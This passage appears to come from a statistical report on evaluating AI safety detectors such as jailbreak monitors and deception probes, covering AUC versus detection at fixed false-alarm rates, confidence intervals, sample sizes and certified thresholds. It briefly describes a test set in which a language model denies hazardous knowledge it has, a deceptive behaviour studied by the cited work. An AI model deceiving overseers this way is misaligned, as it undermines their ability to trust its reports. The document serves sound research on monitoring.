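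This is the most direct way to compare detectors if the operator knows how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but operators seldom do. Few people could say whether missing a request for help with a biological weapon is as bad as a thousand false alarms or a million. An operator who is unsure can calculate net benefit over a range of such ratios. If one detector has the highest net benefit throughout the range, the operator can choose it without knowing the exact ratio.

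The formula also assumes that every false alarm is equally harmful, however many there are. That may be reasonable when a false alarm means a refused request. It fails for a team that can read only 500 alarms a day, because an FPR of 14% would produce about 140,000. Such a team needs to compare detectors at a fixed FPR.

### Hand's objection to AUC

AUC can be calculated without specifying the costs of misses and false alarms, but the statistician David Hand argued in 2009 that it implicitly depends on such costs, and on different ones for each classifier. If an operator always picks the threshold with the lowest expected cost, each threshold is the best one for a particular ratio between the two costs. Hand showed that, under this condition, AUC amounts to a weighted average of the expected cost over many cost ratios. The weight on each ratio depends on how many examples the classifier scores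 near the corresponding threshold, so the weights vary by classifier.

On a balanced test set, A's AUC puts about 2% of its weight on cases in which a false alarm is more than 50 times as bad as a miss, while B's AUC puts about 21% there. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same thresholds are best for an operator who thinks a miss is less than 200 times as bad as a false alarm. The weight AUC gives to that operator's priorities therefore depends on which detector is being tested, although those priorities have nothing to do with the detector.

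Hand's alternative, the H-measure, removes the inconsistency by using the same weights for every classifier. His default weights are highest where the two errors matter equally and fall to zero where only one of them matters. The measure ranges from 0, for a classifier whose scores don't help, to 1, for a perfect one. On a balanced test set, it is about 0.69 for A and 0.59 for B. With these weights, it still scores A higher, even though A catches less at a strict false-alarm limit. Someone could shift the weights towards cases where false alarms matter more than misses, but would then have to decide how much more they matter.

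Peter Flach, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri replied in 2011 that the inconsistency comes from assuming that the operator always picks the best threshold. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly chosen example, and the relative cost is equally likely to take any value, expected cost falls linearly as AUC rises, along the same line for every classifier. For people who want to assume the best thresholds, they recommended the area under the cost curve, which plots the lowest expected cost for each relative cost.

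The reply defends AUC's consistency by assuming an operator who sets the threshold without regard to costs. Hand's operator chooses the threshold sensibly but faces a wide range of costs. Neither resembles a company that has decided to accept a 0.1% false alarm rate on its own traffic, so the debate has little bearing on which detector that company should buy.

### When AUC is the better choice

Many researchers study detectors without needing to choose one for use. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) studied how well a language model's activations separate truthful from deceptive answers, and whether that depends on the type of lie. They made AUC their main measure because it doesn't depend on a threshold. They accept that a deployed lie detector would need a strict limit on false positives, and leave that to future work.

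On one of their test sets, AUC revealed a problem that TPR alone would have hidden. The set contains answers in which a model denies having hazardous knowledge that other tests show it has. Logistic regression probes caught at most 1% of these lies at the default threshold of 0.5, as probes that had learned nothing relevant might. But their AUCs at the two layers tested were 0.14 and 0.13, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, so they usually scored the lies as *less* deceptive than the honest answers. Moustafa and colleagues then trained new probes on part of the same test set, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. These probes reached AUCs of 0.94 and 0.95 on the rest of the set, which shows that the information needed to detect the lies was available but the original probes had learned a direction that pointed the wrong way.

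A fixed threshold can also make a detector look worse than it is. On another of their test sets, a probe that uses the difference between average activations had an AUC of 0.62 but caught none of the lies at a threshold of 0.5. Its ranking was better than chance, and a lower threshold would have caught some of them. TPR at a fixed FPR avoids this problem because the threshold is set using the detector's scores on the negative examples.

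However, AUC isn't a complete measure of separation. The imaginary privacy attack with an AUC of 0.5005 separates some members perfectly. An overall AUC could miss a rare type of lie in the same way, so it helps to calculate AUC for each type or look at the whole curve.

McDermott and colleagues also recommend AUC for comparing methods when nobody knows how people will use them, because there is then no reason to value one correction to the ranking over another. This fairly describes much research on general classification methods, but it fits safety detectors less well. Their developers usually know that positives will be rare and false alarms unwelcome, even if they don't know exactly how many false alarms will be acceptable.

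The other practical reason to use AUC is that it uses every example, so researchers can often estimate it more precisely than the TPR at 1% FPR. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial AUC may also lack the statistical power to detect a real difference. On a small test set, researchers may be able to tell which of two detectors has the higher AUC but not which catches more at 1% FPR. Even so, they can't substitute AUC for the TPR if the operator's decision depends on the TPR.

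### Choose the measure before seeing the results

A beats B on AUC, the H-measure and precision-recall area with a balanced test set, while B beats A on TPR at 1% FPR, partial AUC and precision-recall area at a realistic base rate, so each developer could truthfully report that its own detector is better. The measure should therefore be chosen in advance, as MedCalc advises for the range of a partial AUC. For a detector that will block requests or alert reviewers, the main measure should normally be the TPR at the operator's budget, or at several plausible budgets if that budget is unknown.

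A paper can still report the other measures. McDermott and colleagues, for instance, give advice on choosing between AUC and precision-recall area, but they do not mean it as a reason to leave either out. Publishing each example's score and label, where the data can be shared, would be even more useful. Every measure in this section can be calculated from those scores and labels, though some also need a base rate or a pair of costs. An operator with a budget of 0.3% would then not have to rely on a table that stops at 1%.

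## How is a confidence interval for an AUC computed from a small evaluation set?

A detector with an AUC of 0.95 on 30 positives and 30 negatives could well have had 0.92 or 0.98 on another 60 examples from the same source. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true AUC, which is the AUC the detector would have on an unlimited supply of such examples. If we drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, 95% of the intervals should contain the true AUC. The percentage that actually do is the method's coverage, and for some popular methods it is well below 95% when the set is small and the AUC is high. The methods below also assume that the examples are independent, but several rewrites of one jailbreak are not.

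### Why 900 pairs are not 900 observations

Thirty positives and 30 negatives make 900 pairs, and an AUC of 0.95 means that the detector ranks 45 of them wrongly. If the pairs were independent, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured AUC and the true one) would be

√(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 900) = 0.007

and the interval would run from 0.94 to 0.96. But each example takes part in 30 pairs. Suppose one positive is an unusually subtle jailbreak that scores below 20 of the negatives. It accounts for 20 of the 45 errors by itself, and if the evaluator had happened to draw an easy jailbreak in its place, the AUC would have been 0.97.

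The correct standard error here is about 0.03, four times the naive one. Fifty-five independent pairs would give the same precision but would require 110 examples, because no example could appear twice. Reusing examples in many pairs is therefore worthwhile, although it adds much less information than the same number of independent pairs would. Hanley and McNeil likewise found that the 2,958 pairs from their 109 CT images gave an AUC about as precise as one from 100 independent pairs, which would have required 200 images.

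### The Hanley-McNeil formula

Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error takes the shared examples into account. Write θ for the AUC, m for the number of positives and n for the number of negatives. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is

variance = [θ(1 − θ) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] ÷ (m × n)

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore the same random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. If the two comparisons that share an example were independent, Q₁ and Q₂ would both equal θ² and only the first term would remain. They are larger than θ² because a low-scoring negative tends to fall below both positives, and a high-scoring positive tends to outscore both negatives.

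Q₁ and Q₂ depend on how the scores are distributed. An evaluator can estimate them from the data, but Hanley and McNeil also gave a shortcut that needs only the AUC. If the scores of both classes follow exponential distributions,

Q₁ = θ ÷ (2 − θ)

Q₂ = 2θ² ÷ (1 + θ)

For an AUC of 0.95, these are 0.9048 and 0.9256, and θ² is 0.9025. With 30 examples in each class, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.048, 0.066 and 0.671. They add up to 0.784, and dividing by 900 gives a variance of 0.00087 and a standard error of 0.030.

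Hanley and McNeil found that the choice of distribution made little difference to the standard error. For the CT images, the shortcut gave 0.031, calculating directly from the ratings gave 0.032, and fitting a pair of normal distributions gave 0.030. The shortcut is convenient for checking published results because it can be used without the individual scores. For example, an AUC of 0.91 on McKenzie and colleagues' set of 86 medical dialogues would have a standard error of 0.033.

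### Would more negatives help?

Harmless examples are usually much easier to collect than attacks, but adding more of them does little to make up for having only 30 positives. As the number of negatives, n, grows, the variance approaches (Q₂ − θ²) ÷ m. Under the exponential model, unlimited negatives would lower the standard error only from 0.030 to 0.028.

That discouraging result depends heavily on the model, even though the total does not. For an AUC of 0.95, the exponential distribution of the positives has a mean 19 times that of the negatives, and an equally large spread. Nearly all of the uncertainty therefore comes from the positives. With other distributions the split can be even, or go the other way:

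| Distribution of the scores | Standard error, 30 and 30 | 30 positives, unlimited negatives | Unlimited positives, 30 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| Normal, equal spreads | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Detector A: normal, negatives more spread out | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.023 |
| 5% of positives below every negative, the rest above | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 |

Detector A, from the earlier comparison with detector B, has an AUC of 0.952. Extra negatives would more than halve the standard error for a detector like this. The bottom row describes a detector that scores 95% of attacks above every negative and the other 5% below every negative. Its AUC is the share of sampled attacks in the first group, so negatives beyond the first don't reduce the standard error. This detector is also the worst case for total variance, because no distribution of scores gives a variance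 above θ(1 − θ) divided by the number of examples in the smaller class.

### DeLong's method

Elizabeth DeLong, David DeLong and Daniel Clarke-Pearson published a method in 1988 that avoids assuming a distribution. It requires every example's score and takes four steps:

1. For each positive, find the share of negatives that it outscores, counting ties as half.
2. For each negative, find the share of positives that outscore it, again counting ties as half.
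3. Calculate the sample variance of each list of shares. Both lists have the AUC as their average.
4. Divide the positives' variance by m and the negatives' variance by n, and add the results. The square root is the standard error.

The two detectors with ten scores each, from the start of the report, are small enough to work through by hand:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of negatives that each positive beats | 5/6, 5/6, 5/6, 4/6 | 1, 1, 4/6, 2/6 |
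| Share of positives that beat each negative | 0, 3/4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2/4, 2/4, 3/4, 3/4, 1, 1 |
| AUC (average of either list) | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Variance of the positives' shares | 0.007 | 0.102 |
| Variance of the negatives' shares | 0.160 | 0.050 |
| Variance of the AUC | 0.007/4 + 0.160/6 = 0.028 | 0.102/4 + 0.050/6 = 0.034 |
| Standard error | 0.17 | 0.18 |

For Detector 1, 94% of the variance comes from the negatives, and nearly all of that comes from the harmless example that scored 0.95. For Detector 2, three-quarters of the variance comes from the positives, two of which scored low. The evaluator can therefore also use this method to decide which class to collect more of. The exponential shortcut doesn't help with that decision, because its split of the variance between the classes follows from its assumption rather than from the individual scores.

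Some software and papers call DeLong's interval the "Mann-Whitney" interval, which is credited to Sen. Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025) prove in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics* that the two are identical, and point out that an earlier study had compared them as if they were different methods.

### Keeping the interval below 1

The plain 95% interval is the AUC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For an AUC of 0.95 with 30 examples in each class, this is

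0.95 ± 1.96 × 0.0295 = 0.89 to 1.01

When the true AUC is close to 1, measured AUCs can fall well below it but not far above it, because an AUC can't exceed 1. A symmetric interval ignores this skew, so its lower end is too high. Some software cuts the interval off at 1, but this doesn't correct the more serious error at the lower end. Hanley and McNeil advised against symmetric intervals when the equivalent number of independent pairs, multiplied by 1 − θ, is below five. Here the product is 55 × 0.05, or less than three.

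The usual remedy is to calculate the interval on the logit scale and convert it back. The logit of θ is ln(θ ÷ (1 − θ)), which can take any value. On this scale the standard error becomes the original one divided by θ(1 − θ). The example takes three steps:

logit(0.95) = 2.94, with a standard error of 0.0295 ÷ 0.0475 = 0.62

2.94 ± 1.96 × 0.62 = 1.73 to 4.16

converted back: 0.85 to 0.98

This interval extends 0.10 below the measured AUC but only 0.03 above it. An evaluator who reported the plain interval would claim that the AUC is probably at least 0.89, although 0.86 is also quite compatible with the data. The conversion works with any standard error, including DeLong's. It gives 0.82 to 0.96 for the AUC of 0.91 on 86 dialogues, and 0.34 to 0.97 for Detector 1 with its ten scores, so that test set couldn't establish that Detector 1 is better than chance.

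### How often do these intervals contain the true AUC?

Researchers measure coverage by simulation. They choose score distributions with a known AUC, draw thousands of small samples, calculate an interval from each one, and count how many intervals contain the known value.

In *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014) simulated 10,000 evaluation sets per setting, using normally distributed scores with equal spread in both classes. The sets had 40, 100 or 200 examples, half of them positive, and true AUCs around 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. The plain DeLong interval reached 95% coverage only with 200 examples and an AUC of 0.7, and its coverage fell as the AUC rose or the set shrank. In *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, Shu and Zou (2022) tested the logit version of DeLong's interval, also with normal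 scores and 10,000 samples per setting, but let the two classes differ in size and spread.

| Simulation | Examples | True AUC | Plain DeLong | Logit DeLong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kampf and colleagues | 20 | 0.76 | 90% | |
| Kampf and colleagues | 20 | 0.92 | 79% | |
| Kampf and colleagues | 200 | 0.92 | 94% | |
| Kottas and colleagues | 40 | 0.9 | 89% | 95% to 96% |
| Shu and Zou | 63 | 0.9 | | 95% |

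With 40 examples and an AUC of 0.9, the plain interval missed the true AUC about 11% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Two other plain intervals did about as badly. An older method by Bamber missed 12% of the time, and one that fits normal distributions to the scores missed 10%. The logit interval was accurate or slightly too wide.

The 79% in the second row has a partly separate cause. With ten positives, ten negatives and a true AUC of 0.92, every positive scores higher than every negative in about 9% of samples. DeLong's standard error is then zero, so the interval is a single point at 1 and excludes the true AUC.

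None of these simulations has a true AUC above about 0.92, while reported AUCs for deception and harmful-prompt probes are often 0.95 to 0.99. The plain interval's coverage worsened as the AUC rose, so there is no reason to expect it to improve at these higher values. The logit interval is probably still much better, but any estimate of its accuracy with 60 examples and an AUC of 0.98 is an extrapolation. The simulations also draw all the positives from one smooth distribution. A real test set may contain a few attacks of a kind that the detector can't recognize at all, which is closer to the worst case in the earlier table.

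Kottas and colleagues also tested the logit interval outside their main setting. Its median coverage was still 95% with twice as many examples in one class as in the other, and it was only slightly too narrow at a ratio of nine to one. It still performed well when they sorted the scores into five categories, as a prompted monitor with a short scale would, although the results varied more between settings.

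They proposed a simpler interval for readers who know only a published AUC and the total number of examples, N:

θ ± 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ) ÷ (0.75 × N − 1))

For an AUC of 0.95 and 60 examples, this formula gives a standard error of 0.033, close to the Hanley-McNeil value. But it assumes the classes are about the same size, and its median coverage fell to 76% when one class had nine times as many examples as the other. Safety test sets often have many more negatives than positives, and the Hanley-McNeil formula with the actual class sizes is better for those sets.

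### One trained detector or the method behind it?

All these intervals treat the detector as fixed and the test examples as random, so they leave out variation from the training data, which can matter a lot. Kampf and colleagues trained logistic regressions, the same kind of model as many linear probes, on 800 simulated examples with 100 input features each and tested them on another 200. DeLong's interval contained the fitted model's AUC in 95% of runs, but it contained the AUC the model would have had with its true coefficients in only 68%. With ten features, both figures were 95%.

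A confidence interval computed from the evaluation set is the right one for an operator who is about to deploy a particular trained probe. A researcher who wants to claim that a *type* of probe has an AUC of 0.95 also needs to retrain it on different data and measure how much the AUC changes. A probe on a language model's activations may have thousands of inputs and only a few hundred training examples, so its AUC could depend on which examples it was trained on.

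### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap replaces the formulas with resampling. To calculate a percentile interval from 30 positives and 30 negatives, the evaluator draws 30 positives at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and does the same for the negatives. The evaluator then calculates the AUC of the new set, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results. The interval can't go above 1, and it usually extends further below the estimated AUC than above it, as it should.

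Resampling each class separately keeps the class sizes fixed. If an evaluator resamples all the examples together, the number of positives varies, and when there are very few, some resamples may contain none, which leaves the AUC undefined. With five positives and 250 negatives, this happens about once in 160 resamples. Joint resampling makes sense in principle if the class sizes were random, as when somebody labels the next 500 conversations without knowing how many will be positive. Kampf and colleagues designed formula-based intervals for that situation. With 200 or more examples, these came close to DeLong's, but with 20 they were far too narrow. With 20 examples and a true AUC of 0.92, the plain version contained the true value in 0.4% of samples, and the logit version never did.

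Tasche (2009), in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, tested the bootstrap with very few positives, which in this case are borrowers who default. Banks want to know how well a credit score ranks the borrowers who will default above those who won't, but a portfolio of business loans may have fewer than 20 defaults in a year. Tasche simulated samples of 5 to 50 defaulters, each with 250 other borrowers, using normally distributed scores and a true AUC of 0.716. For each number of defaulters, he drew 100 samples and took 999 bootstrap resamples of each, resampling defaulters and non-defaulters separately.

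With 15 or fewer defaulters, both the bootstrap and a plain interval based on the normal distribution had coverage below 95%, but the plain interval was clearly closer to 95%. With 20 or more defaulters, the differences were negligible. Each setting had only 100 samples, so a measured coverage of 95% has a standard error of about two percentage points, and small differences in these results mean little. In a second experiment, borrowers received one of 17 grades instead of a continuous score. Coverage was more erratic and dropped to 90% or lower even with 40 defaulters.

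The bootstrap works poorly on small samples partly because five examples can form only 126 different resamples, and six can form 462. Seven is the smallest number of examples that can form more than the thousand or so resamples textbooks recommend drawing, with 1,716. The bootstrap also tends to understate the spread of a small sample. With five positives, their contribution to the standard error is about 11% too low, but with 30 it is less than 2% too low.

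Tasche used the "basic" bootstrap, which reflects the resampled AUCs around the measured one. Its difference from the percentile bootstrap matters more at high AUCs. Suppose the measured AUC is 0.95 and the middle 95% of the resampled AUCs run from 0.88 to 0.99. The percentile interval is then 0.88 to 0.99, while the basic interval is 2 × 0.95 − 0.99 to 2 × 0.95 − 0.88, or 0.91 to 1.02. The basic interval extends above 1, and its longer side is at the top. Tasche's results therefore provide little evidence about how the percentile interval would perform at 0.95, but the shortage of distinct resamples affects both versions. The percentile bootstrap is a reasonable check on the logit interval with 30 or more examples in each class, but neither interval is trustworthy with ten.

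### When every positive outscores every negative

A good detector tested on a small set quite often has an AUC of exactly 1. Every positive then scores above every negative, so in DeLong's method every share is 1 and both variances are zero. Every bootstrap resample also has an AUC of 1, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. The logit interval doesn't exist, because the logit of 1 is infinite. Software may also report an interval that doesn't contain the AUC. Anderson (2009), in *Roctab and binomial exact confidence interval*, asked other users of the statistics program Stata how to interpret its output for a test with 109 observations, which showed an AUC of 1, a standard error of 0 and an "exact" 95% interval from 0.0002 to 0.05. A StataCorp employee supplied a fix.

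A detector with a perfect AUC on 30 positives and 30 negatives can still have a true AUC below 1. Randomly matching each positive with a different negative gives 30 independent pairs, because no two pairs share an example. If the true AUC is θ, the detector ranks all 30 pairs correctly with probability θ³⁰. That probability is 2.5% when θ is 0.884, so 0.884 is the lower end of a 95% interval. When the classes differ in size, the exponent is the number of examples in the smaller class.

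This limit may look too cautious, since it uses only 30 of the 900 pairs. But for some detectors it is exactly right. Take one that ranks nine attacks in ten above everything harmless and the tenth below everything harmless. Its true AUC is 0.90, and it has a perfect result whenever the 30 sampled attacks all happen to be of the kind it can see, which has a chance of 0.9³⁰, or 4%. No method can justify a limit above 0.884 without ruling out detectors of this sort. Higher limits are available to evaluators who are willing to assume something about the scores:

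| Method, for an AUC of 1 on 30 positives and 30 negatives | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| DeLong or bootstrap | 1.000 |
| Kottas and colleagues' simple interval with a continuity correction | 0.992 |
| Normal scores with equal spreads | about 0.98 |
| Wilson interval, treating the 60 examples as 60 trials | 0.940 |
| Hanley-McNeil formula, solved for the true AUC | 0.933 |
| Thirty separate pairs | 0.884 |

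The continuity correction in the second row widens the simple interval by 1/(2N) at each end. At an AUC of 1 the simple interval has zero width, so the correction supplies all of the width. Kottas and colleagues note that the interval can still be calculated in this case, but it is far too narrow to be useful here. The third row is the true AUC at which samples from two normal distributions would separate completely 2.5% of the time. It is much higher than 0.884 because normal distributions with an AUC of 0.9 overlap substantially, and 60 examples would almost certainly show the overlap.

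The Wilson interval is standard for proportions. Kottas and colleagues included it because it always stays between 0 and 1 and needs only the AUC estimate θ and the number of examples N. However, it treats 60 examples as 60 independent trials, which has no strict justification. If the detector that is blind to some attacks had a true AUC of 0.93, it would get a perfect result 11% of the time, and the Wilson interval would exclude 0.93 in every one of those cases.

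The fifth row applies the Hanley-McNeil formula in reverse. The evaluator looks for the lowest true AUC whose own standard error puts the measured value within 1.96 standard errors, rather than calculating a standard error from the measured AUC. For a measured AUC of 1, this lower limit is 0.933, where the standard error is 0.034 and 1.96 times that is 0.067, the distance to 1. The procedure also works for lower AUCs. For the measured 0.95 it gives 0.85 to 0.98, the same as the logit interval, so an evaluator could use it throughout.

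*Various Methods to Estimate the AUC* (Feng, Manevski and Pohar Perme, 2020) documents a package for the programming language R that offers many ways to compute the interval, including a corrected version of DeLong's method and Bayesian methods for normal or exponential scores. The package defaults to a method that Robert Newcombe recommended in 2006, so users have to select DeLong's explicitly.

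For a safety detector, the cautious limit seems the most sensible one to report, because the evaluator should worry about rare types of attack that the detector misses. For this lower limit to reach 0.95, a detector needs a perfect score on 72 examples of each class, and for it to reach 0.99, a perfect score on 368 of each.

### How many examples are enough?

To plan a test set, researchers must guess the standard error before they have any scores. Blume (2009), in *Bounding Sample Size Projections for the Area Under a ROC Curve*, warns that the required sample size is very sensitive to assumptions about the variance, which depends on two quantities that researchers can rarely estimate reliably in advance. The table below uses the Hanley-McNeil formula with exponential scores and the logit interval. Each entry is the number of positives required, with an equal number of negatives.

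| Total width of the 95% interval | AUC 0.8 | AUC 0.9 | AUC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 39 | 24 | 18 |
| 0.10 | 152 | 83 | 49 |
| 0.05 | 602 | 317 | 167 |
| 0.02 | about 3,760 | about 1,960 | about 990 |

At an AUC of 0.95, an interval 0.10 wide runs from 0.88 to 0.98. Halving the width takes three to four times as many examples. A higher AUC needs fewer examples for the same width, but it also calls for a narrower interval. Raising the AUC from 0.95 to 0.97 reduces misranked pairs by 40%, but an interval 0.10 wide can't distinguish the two. The entries below about 30 are less reliable because the simulations provide little support for the logit interval on such small sets.

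If the detector might be unable to detect some attacks at all, the evaluator can plan for the worst case instead. A confidence interval 0.10 wide then requires 247 positives at an AUC of 0.8, 145 at 0.9 and 90 at 0.95, which is 60% to 85% more than in the table. Shu and Zou also caution that the exponential model can lead to samples that are too small.

Another limitation of the table, and of any plan based on an expected width, is that the interval has only about an even chance of being as narrow as intended, because the measured AUC and its standard error will differ from the planned values. Shu and Zou therefore choose the sample size so that the lower end of the interval will be above a chosen value with a chosen probability, which they call assurance. Suppose the true AUC is 0.9 and the evaluator wants the lower end to be above 0.85. With equal class sizes and equal spreads, this takes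 202 examples in total for a 50% chance and 412 for an 80% chance. If the lower end only needs to be above 0.80, the totals fall to 66 and 136.

The formula that gives 412 examples requires a guess at the ratio of the two classes' spreads. If the negatives' scores are twice as spread out as the positives', the number rises to 456. An older, widely used variance formula doesn't require this guess, but it gives 650 examples, which in simulations with equal spreads produced an assurance of 97% instead of the intended 80%. Collecting about 240 extra examples may be reasonable when they are harmless prompts from a public collection. When half of them are working jailbreaks that people have to write and check by hand, it would take less work to run a small pilot first and use DeLong's two variances to see which class contributes more of the uncertainty.

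## How precisely can detection at a low false positive rate be measured?

Detector B catches 58% of attacks at 1% FPR. An estimate of that figure from 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts has two separate sources of error. The first is the sample of attacks, since B could easily catch 52 or 64 of the 100. The second is the threshold, which the evaluator has to set using the ten or so highest-scoring harmless prompts. A different sample of 1,000 harmless prompts would give a different threshold, which would change the measured TPR even if the attacks stayed the same.

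### Adding up the two errors

Koopmeiners and Feng (2011), in *Asymptotic properties of the sequential empirical ROC, PPV and NPV curves*, give an approximate variance that covers both errors, building on a 1996 result by Hsieh and Turnbull. With m positives and n negatives, it is

variance = TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ m + slope² × FPR × (1 − FPR) ÷ n

The first term is the ordinary variance of a proportion, and the second is the variance added by uncertainty in the threshold. With 1,000 negatives and a target of 1%, the threshold's true FPR typically differs from the target by √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.31 percentage points. Multiplying that difference by the slope of the ROC curve at 1% FPR gives the resulting error in the TPR. The slope is 8.8 for detector B, which gives an error of 2.8 points, and 19.9 for detector A, which gives 6.3 points.

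The table shows what this means for a test set with 100 positives.

| Detector | Negatives | Standard error from the positives alone | Full standard error | Share of variance from the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10,000 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 3% |
| B | 1,000 | 0.049 | 0.057 | 24% |
| B | 200 | 0.049 | 0.079 | 61% |
| A | 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.050 | 15% |
| A | 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.078 | 65% |
| A | 200 | 0.046 | 0.148 | 90% |

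A's TPR is harder to measure because many of its positives score close to the threshold, so a small shift in the threshold changes whether many of them are detected. With 200 negatives, a 95% interval for A's TPR of 31% would run from about 2% to 60%.

Adding harmless prompts can be the easiest way to measure detection at a low FPR more precisely, even though it sometimes does little for the precision of an AUC. Doubling the attacks to 200 would lower A's standard error only from 0.148 to 0.144. Raising the number of harmless prompts from 200 to 1,000 would nearly halve it.

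To use the formula, an evaluator must estimate the slope, which equals the density of the positives' scores at the threshold divided by the density of the negatives' scores there. One way is to read it off the measured curve. Between 0.5% and 1.5% FPR, B's true curve rises by 9.5 percentage points, which gives a slope of 9.5, close to the correct 8.8. But with 100 positives, that rise corresponds to nine or ten attacks, and another sample could have had six or thirteen.

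The formula is also a large-sample approximation, and at low FPRs its accuracy depends on how many negatives lie above the threshold. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026), which derives a similar interval for two-group experiments, shows that its variance estimate approaches the right value as the sample grows, but it shows this only for a fixed FPR, not for one that shrinks with the sample. At 1% FPR, only two of 200 negatives lie above the threshold, so the figures in the rows for 200 negatives are rough. At 0.1% FPR, only one of 1,000 negatives does, and the formula is of little use.

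### Why a binomial interval is too narrow

An evaluator can easily leave out the second term by finding the threshold, counting the positives above it, and calculating an interval for a proportion, such as the Wilson interval. This method treats the threshold as if it had been known in advance.

Dowd, Blette and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis*, simulated the consequences. They drew normally distributed scores with equal spreads and class means 1.5 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. For each setting they generated 1,000 samples and calculated two 95% intervals for the TPR at a given FPR, a Wilson interval and a percentile bootstrap interval. The bootstrap found the threshold again in each of 3,000 resamples. The table shows how often each interval contained the true TPR.

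| FPR | True TPR | Wilson, 30 per class | Bootstrap, 30 per class | Wilson, 60 per class | Bootstrap, 60 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | 10% | 31% | 30% | 37% | 40% |
| 2.15% | 30% | 59% | 84% | 60% | 91% |
| 6.7% | 50% | 73% | 96% | 72% | 96% |
| 16.5% | 70% | 75% | 97% | 78% | 97% |
| 41.4% | 90% | 94% | 96% | 89% | 98% |

Doubling the sample barely improves the Wilson interval's coverage, because the errors from the positives and the negatives shrink together and the interval still accounts only for the positives. The variance formula predicts this coverage. At 6.7% FPR with 60 examples per class, the full standard error is 0.118, but the positives alone give 0.065. An interval based on 0.065 should contain the true TPR about 71% of the time, close to the 72% found in the simulation. By the same reasoning, a binomial interval would have about 91% coverage for detector B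 with 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, but only 46% for detector A with 200 negatives.

The bootstrap works well in the lower three rows and fails in the top one. With 30 negatives, the strictest threshold the data can support is the highest negative score, and on average about 3% of all negatives exceed it. The estimated TPR at 0.27% FPR therefore averaged 31% when the true value was 10%. The estimate at 2.15% FPR was also 31%, because both rows used the same threshold. Resampling can't correct this, because no resample contains a negative that scores higher than the highest one in the original sample. A bootstrap interval around a TPR at 0.1% FPR from a few hundred negatives has the same defect.

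### When the threshold is already fixed

A binomial interval is correct for the TPR or FPR at a particular threshold if the evaluator fixes that threshold on one set of harmless prompts and then scores a fresh test set. The two rates are then ordinary proportions from independent samples. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) describes this as the simplest kind of inference about a ROC curve, and notes that the independence makes a joint confidence rectangle easy to construct.

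If the detector flags 58 of 100 attacks and 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts, the 95% Wilson intervals are 48% to 67% for the TPR and 0.5% to 1.8% for the FPR. For both to hold together with 95% confidence, each interval has to be calculated at about 97.5% confidence, which makes it slightly wider. The uncertainty about the threshold remains, but it is now visible in the FPR interval.

An operator who has already chosen a threshold should probably prefer this form, because it describes the detector that will run. A reported "TPR at 1% FPR" is the other claim, so its interval needs to include the error in the threshold.

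### Is it enough to have 100 negatives?

Bajwa and Poesio require at least 100 negatives before they report a TPR at 1% FPR, which is a loose minimum as a general rule. It doesn't affect their own figures, which all come from sets with at least 347 negatives. However, they give intervals for their AUCs but not for these TPRs.

With 100 negatives and one false alarm allowed, the threshold is the second-highest negative score. The true FPR at that score averages about 2% and exceeds 1% in 74% of samples. In the middle 95% of samples, it is between 0.24% and 5.4%. Detector A's TPR is 11% at an FPR of 0.24% and 72% at an FPR of 5.4%, so a paper could report almost any value in between as "TPR at 1% FPR", even with unlimited attacks to test on.

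A few hundred negatives also leave a wide margin of error. Bajwa and Poesio's best sycophancy probe caught 20.0% of the positives, with 500 replies of each kind. Sampling error in the positives alone gives that rate a standard error of 0.018. If the scores were normal with equal spreads, the ROC curve's slope at that point would be about 10.5, and including sampling error in the negatives would raise the standard error to about 0.05.

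### Certified thresholds

An operator with a firm budget may want to say, with stated confidence, that the true FPR is no higher than 1%, rather than just have an estimate centred on 1%. Neyman-Pearson classification addresses this problem by aiming to find the classifier that catches the most positives among those whose FPR stays within a budget, much as a hypothesis test first limits the chance of a false rejection.

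The usual practice is to set the threshold so that the share of flagged negatives in the sample equals the budget, but this doesn't reliably keep the true false positive rate (FPR) within the budget. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 examples each, about half of them negatives, and set thresholds for a 5% budget. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Choosing thresholds by five-fold cross-validation was no better.

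Their solution uses the ranks of the calibration scores. Imagine the ideal threshold, which exactly 1% of all harmless traffic would exceed. A threshold below it breaks the budget. If the evaluator uses the highest of n calibration scores, this happens only when all n scores fall below the ideal threshold, which has a chance of 0.99ⁿ. For that chance to be at most 5%, the number of independent negatives must satisfy

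n ≥ log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − budget)

| False-positive budget | Negatives needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Tong and colleagues swap two examples in their discussion and give 45 for the 10% budget, but their formula gives 29. With 100 negatives, this method can certify an FPR no lower than about 3%.

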